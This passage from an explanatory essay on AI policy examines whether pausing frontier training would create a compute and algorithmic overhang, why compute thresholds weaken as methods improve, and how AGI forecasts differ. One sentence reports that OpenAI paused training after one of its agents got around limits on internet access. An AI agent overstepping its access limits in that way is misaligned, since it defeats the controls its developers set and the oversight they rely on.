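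| Available compute, relative to *C*<sub>0</sub> | Transformer-like advantage (*a*/*b* = 0.7) | Steeper advantage (*a*/*b* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 19-fold, or 1.3 years | 1,000-fold, or 3 years |
| 1 million times | 370-fold, or 2.6 years | millionfold, or 6 years |

Even a millionfold surplus of hardware would produce a jump of only six years of AI progress, less than the ten years that AI Impacts calls substantial, though a jump of that size within a few months would still be a great upheaval. Byrnes would reject this calculation because he thinks today's scaling curves don't apply to a different kind of algorithm.

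### Does a pause build an overhang?

Some people have used the idea of an overhang to argue against pausing AI. If governments banned AI progress for five years while chips kept improving, developers could train much larger models as soon as the ban ended, and society would have to absorb several years of progress at once. According to MIRI's page, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave this as a reason for moving quickly in 2023, but his later rush to build more computing hardware showed the reason to be hollow.

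*Against “argument from overhang risk”* distinguishes the claim that a pause does net harm from the claim that it helps less than people expect. An overhang supports the second claim more easily. If AI only catches up with its old trend, nobody faces a more capable system earlier than they would have without the pause. An argument for net harm has to show that the damage from the fast catch-up outweighs the benefit of the extra time.

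In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for cases in which something external had stopped a technology while its most important input kept improving. He examined several hundred graphs and found one partial example. The land speed record hardly moved between 1939 and 1963, after the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Jet engines improved during that time. Once drivers could put jet engines in cars, the record rose quickly for two years, then stalled again just short of the old trend.

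Optical cables looked more like an overhang. Their capacity stopped rising because the next generation needed three changes at once, and it then rose unusually fast. This is a small real-world example of the threshold that people like Byrnes have in mind, though it isn't a precedent for a ban.

Heninger suggested several reasons why such surges are rare. Governments seldom repeal a ban completely. Investors and skilled workers leave a field that might be banned again. Chipmakers would also develop AI chips more slowly if they lost their main customers. A reader of AI Impacts' post objected that progress in most technologies depends on research into the technology itself, whereas progress in AI may depend mainly on compute, which would get cheaper during a pause.

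Moravec described a long period when AI programs were stuck at about 1 MIPS, and that period may be a better precedent than any of Heninger's. A surge followed, but it lasted for years and passed through many intermediate systems.

The size of an overhang also depends on what a pause stops. The following figures illustrate a five-year pause, assuming that chip performance for a given price doubles every two years, methods become three times as efficient every year, and developers' budgets stay the same.

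| What stops | What continues | Increase in effective compute when the pause ends |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Chips and methods | 1,400-fold |
| Large runs and chip production | Methods | 243-fold |
| Large runs and algorithm research | Chips | 6-fold |
| All three | Nothing | None |

In this example, better methods contribute much more to the overhang than better chips. The first row could be too low, since developers might keep buying chips to run existing models and later use all those chips for training. It could also be too high, because researchers can't fully test a scale-dependent method without large runs. However, Forethought considers scale-dependent methods moderate evidence that limits on algorithmic progress won't work if compute keeps growing, since larger runs increase the gains from known methods.

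One commenter on *Against “argument from overhang risk”* thought a halt to large language-model runs might push researchers towards other designs, and so preferred to stop production of the most advanced hardware. The commenter also wanted a limit more than 100 times stricter for systems that clearly scale differently.

The pauses of 2026 have been too short to test these arguments. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that it had stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until August 28. Training compute that grows 4.1-fold a year grows by less than 6 percent in two weeks. In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause after one of its agents got around limits on internet access, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). This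 pause covered the training of its most capable models and their use of tools, but chip production continued. Data centres accounted for $89 billion of Nvidia's $96 billion in quarterly revenue, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (August 2026).

In September, Dario Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies coordinate how fast they advance, with outside evaluators working inside them. Slower growth can also build an overhang. If companies agreed to double their training runs each year instead of quadrupling them, but kept buying chips at the old rate, after three years they would have enough chips for runs eight times as large as the agreement allowed. Any company that left the agreement could use its spare capacity at once.

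### Compute limits lose force as methods improve

Many proposals for a longer halt would limit training compute. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of MIRI describes one in which governments ban training runs above a threshold and move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. He focuses on training because it is much easier to control than the use of a finished model, which may need only a few GPUs to run and fits in about a terabyte of storage. No government can prove to another that it has deleted every copy of a model.

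Better methods weaken such a threshold. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A gaming card that performs 8.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per second can do about 2.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP in a year, about 1/38,000 of a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP training run. A year on one card would be enough to match that run after nine or ten years of progress at the slower rate, or two and a half years at the faster rate. Barnett therefore thinks governments would also have to restrict research for a halt to last more than a few months.

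The fastest rates probably overstate how quickly a threshold would become useless. One reader of MIRI's estimate objected that it relied heavily on LLaMA 3.1 and Grok 3, which used unusually large amounts of compute for their ability. Catch-up rates also include gains from distilling larger models, which an effective ban would prevent developers from training. Methods that work best at scale would lose part of their advantage on a single card. But the kind of brain-like method Byrnes expects would make the threshold useless as soon as the method appeared.

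Some critics fear that a long ban would end in a global police state, because AGI might eventually run on a personal computer. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* replies that restrictions on other technologies have not led to one. Those precedents are less reassuring if AI becomes both extremely dangerous and cheap to make.

### What current forecasts assume

Forecasts of general AI differ partly because they concern different events.

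| Forecaster | Event | Date | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI can replace a company's programmers | mid-2028 and mid-2030 (medians) | Recent trends in AI coding continue |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 | Combined judgement of about 1,900 forecasters |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI outperforms strong professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | 2050 (median, if before 2100) | Panel members' own judgement |
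| Byrnes | Superintelligence from a new method | about 2030 to 2050 | Language models can't get there |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026), from the AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, estimated that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put that length at 16 hours or more for the best model, tested in March. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take about seven more doublings. That would happen in mid-2028 at four months per doubling, or in spring 2030 at the older rate of seven months. This simple extrapolation is not AI Futures' own model, and it starts where METR's measurements become unreliable, because METR has too few tasks longer than 16 hours.

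The later date from the Forecasting Research Institute comes from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Its experts gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median of 2050 assumes this happens, so the overall chance by 2050 is closer to 40 percent. To count as AGI, a system must do better than 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical job, which covers far more than programming. The institute has also reported that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates AI progress.

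Forecasts of when general AI will arrive depend heavily on how it is defined, even when the forecasting method is the same. In July 2026, users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the first general system four years later.

Yann LeCun calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). On that view, the forecast depends on when another method arrives. Alexander and Byrnes both give wide ranges for this that include the early 2030s, so LeCun's view doesn't by itself imply a late date.

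Superintelligence in the 2030s would therefore fit either AI Futures' expectations or Byrnes's, but they differ greatly about the years before it. AI Futures expects language models to take over more and more programming and research. Byrnes expects them to remain useful tools, and he expects the decisive method to seem unimportant until two years or less before superintelligence.
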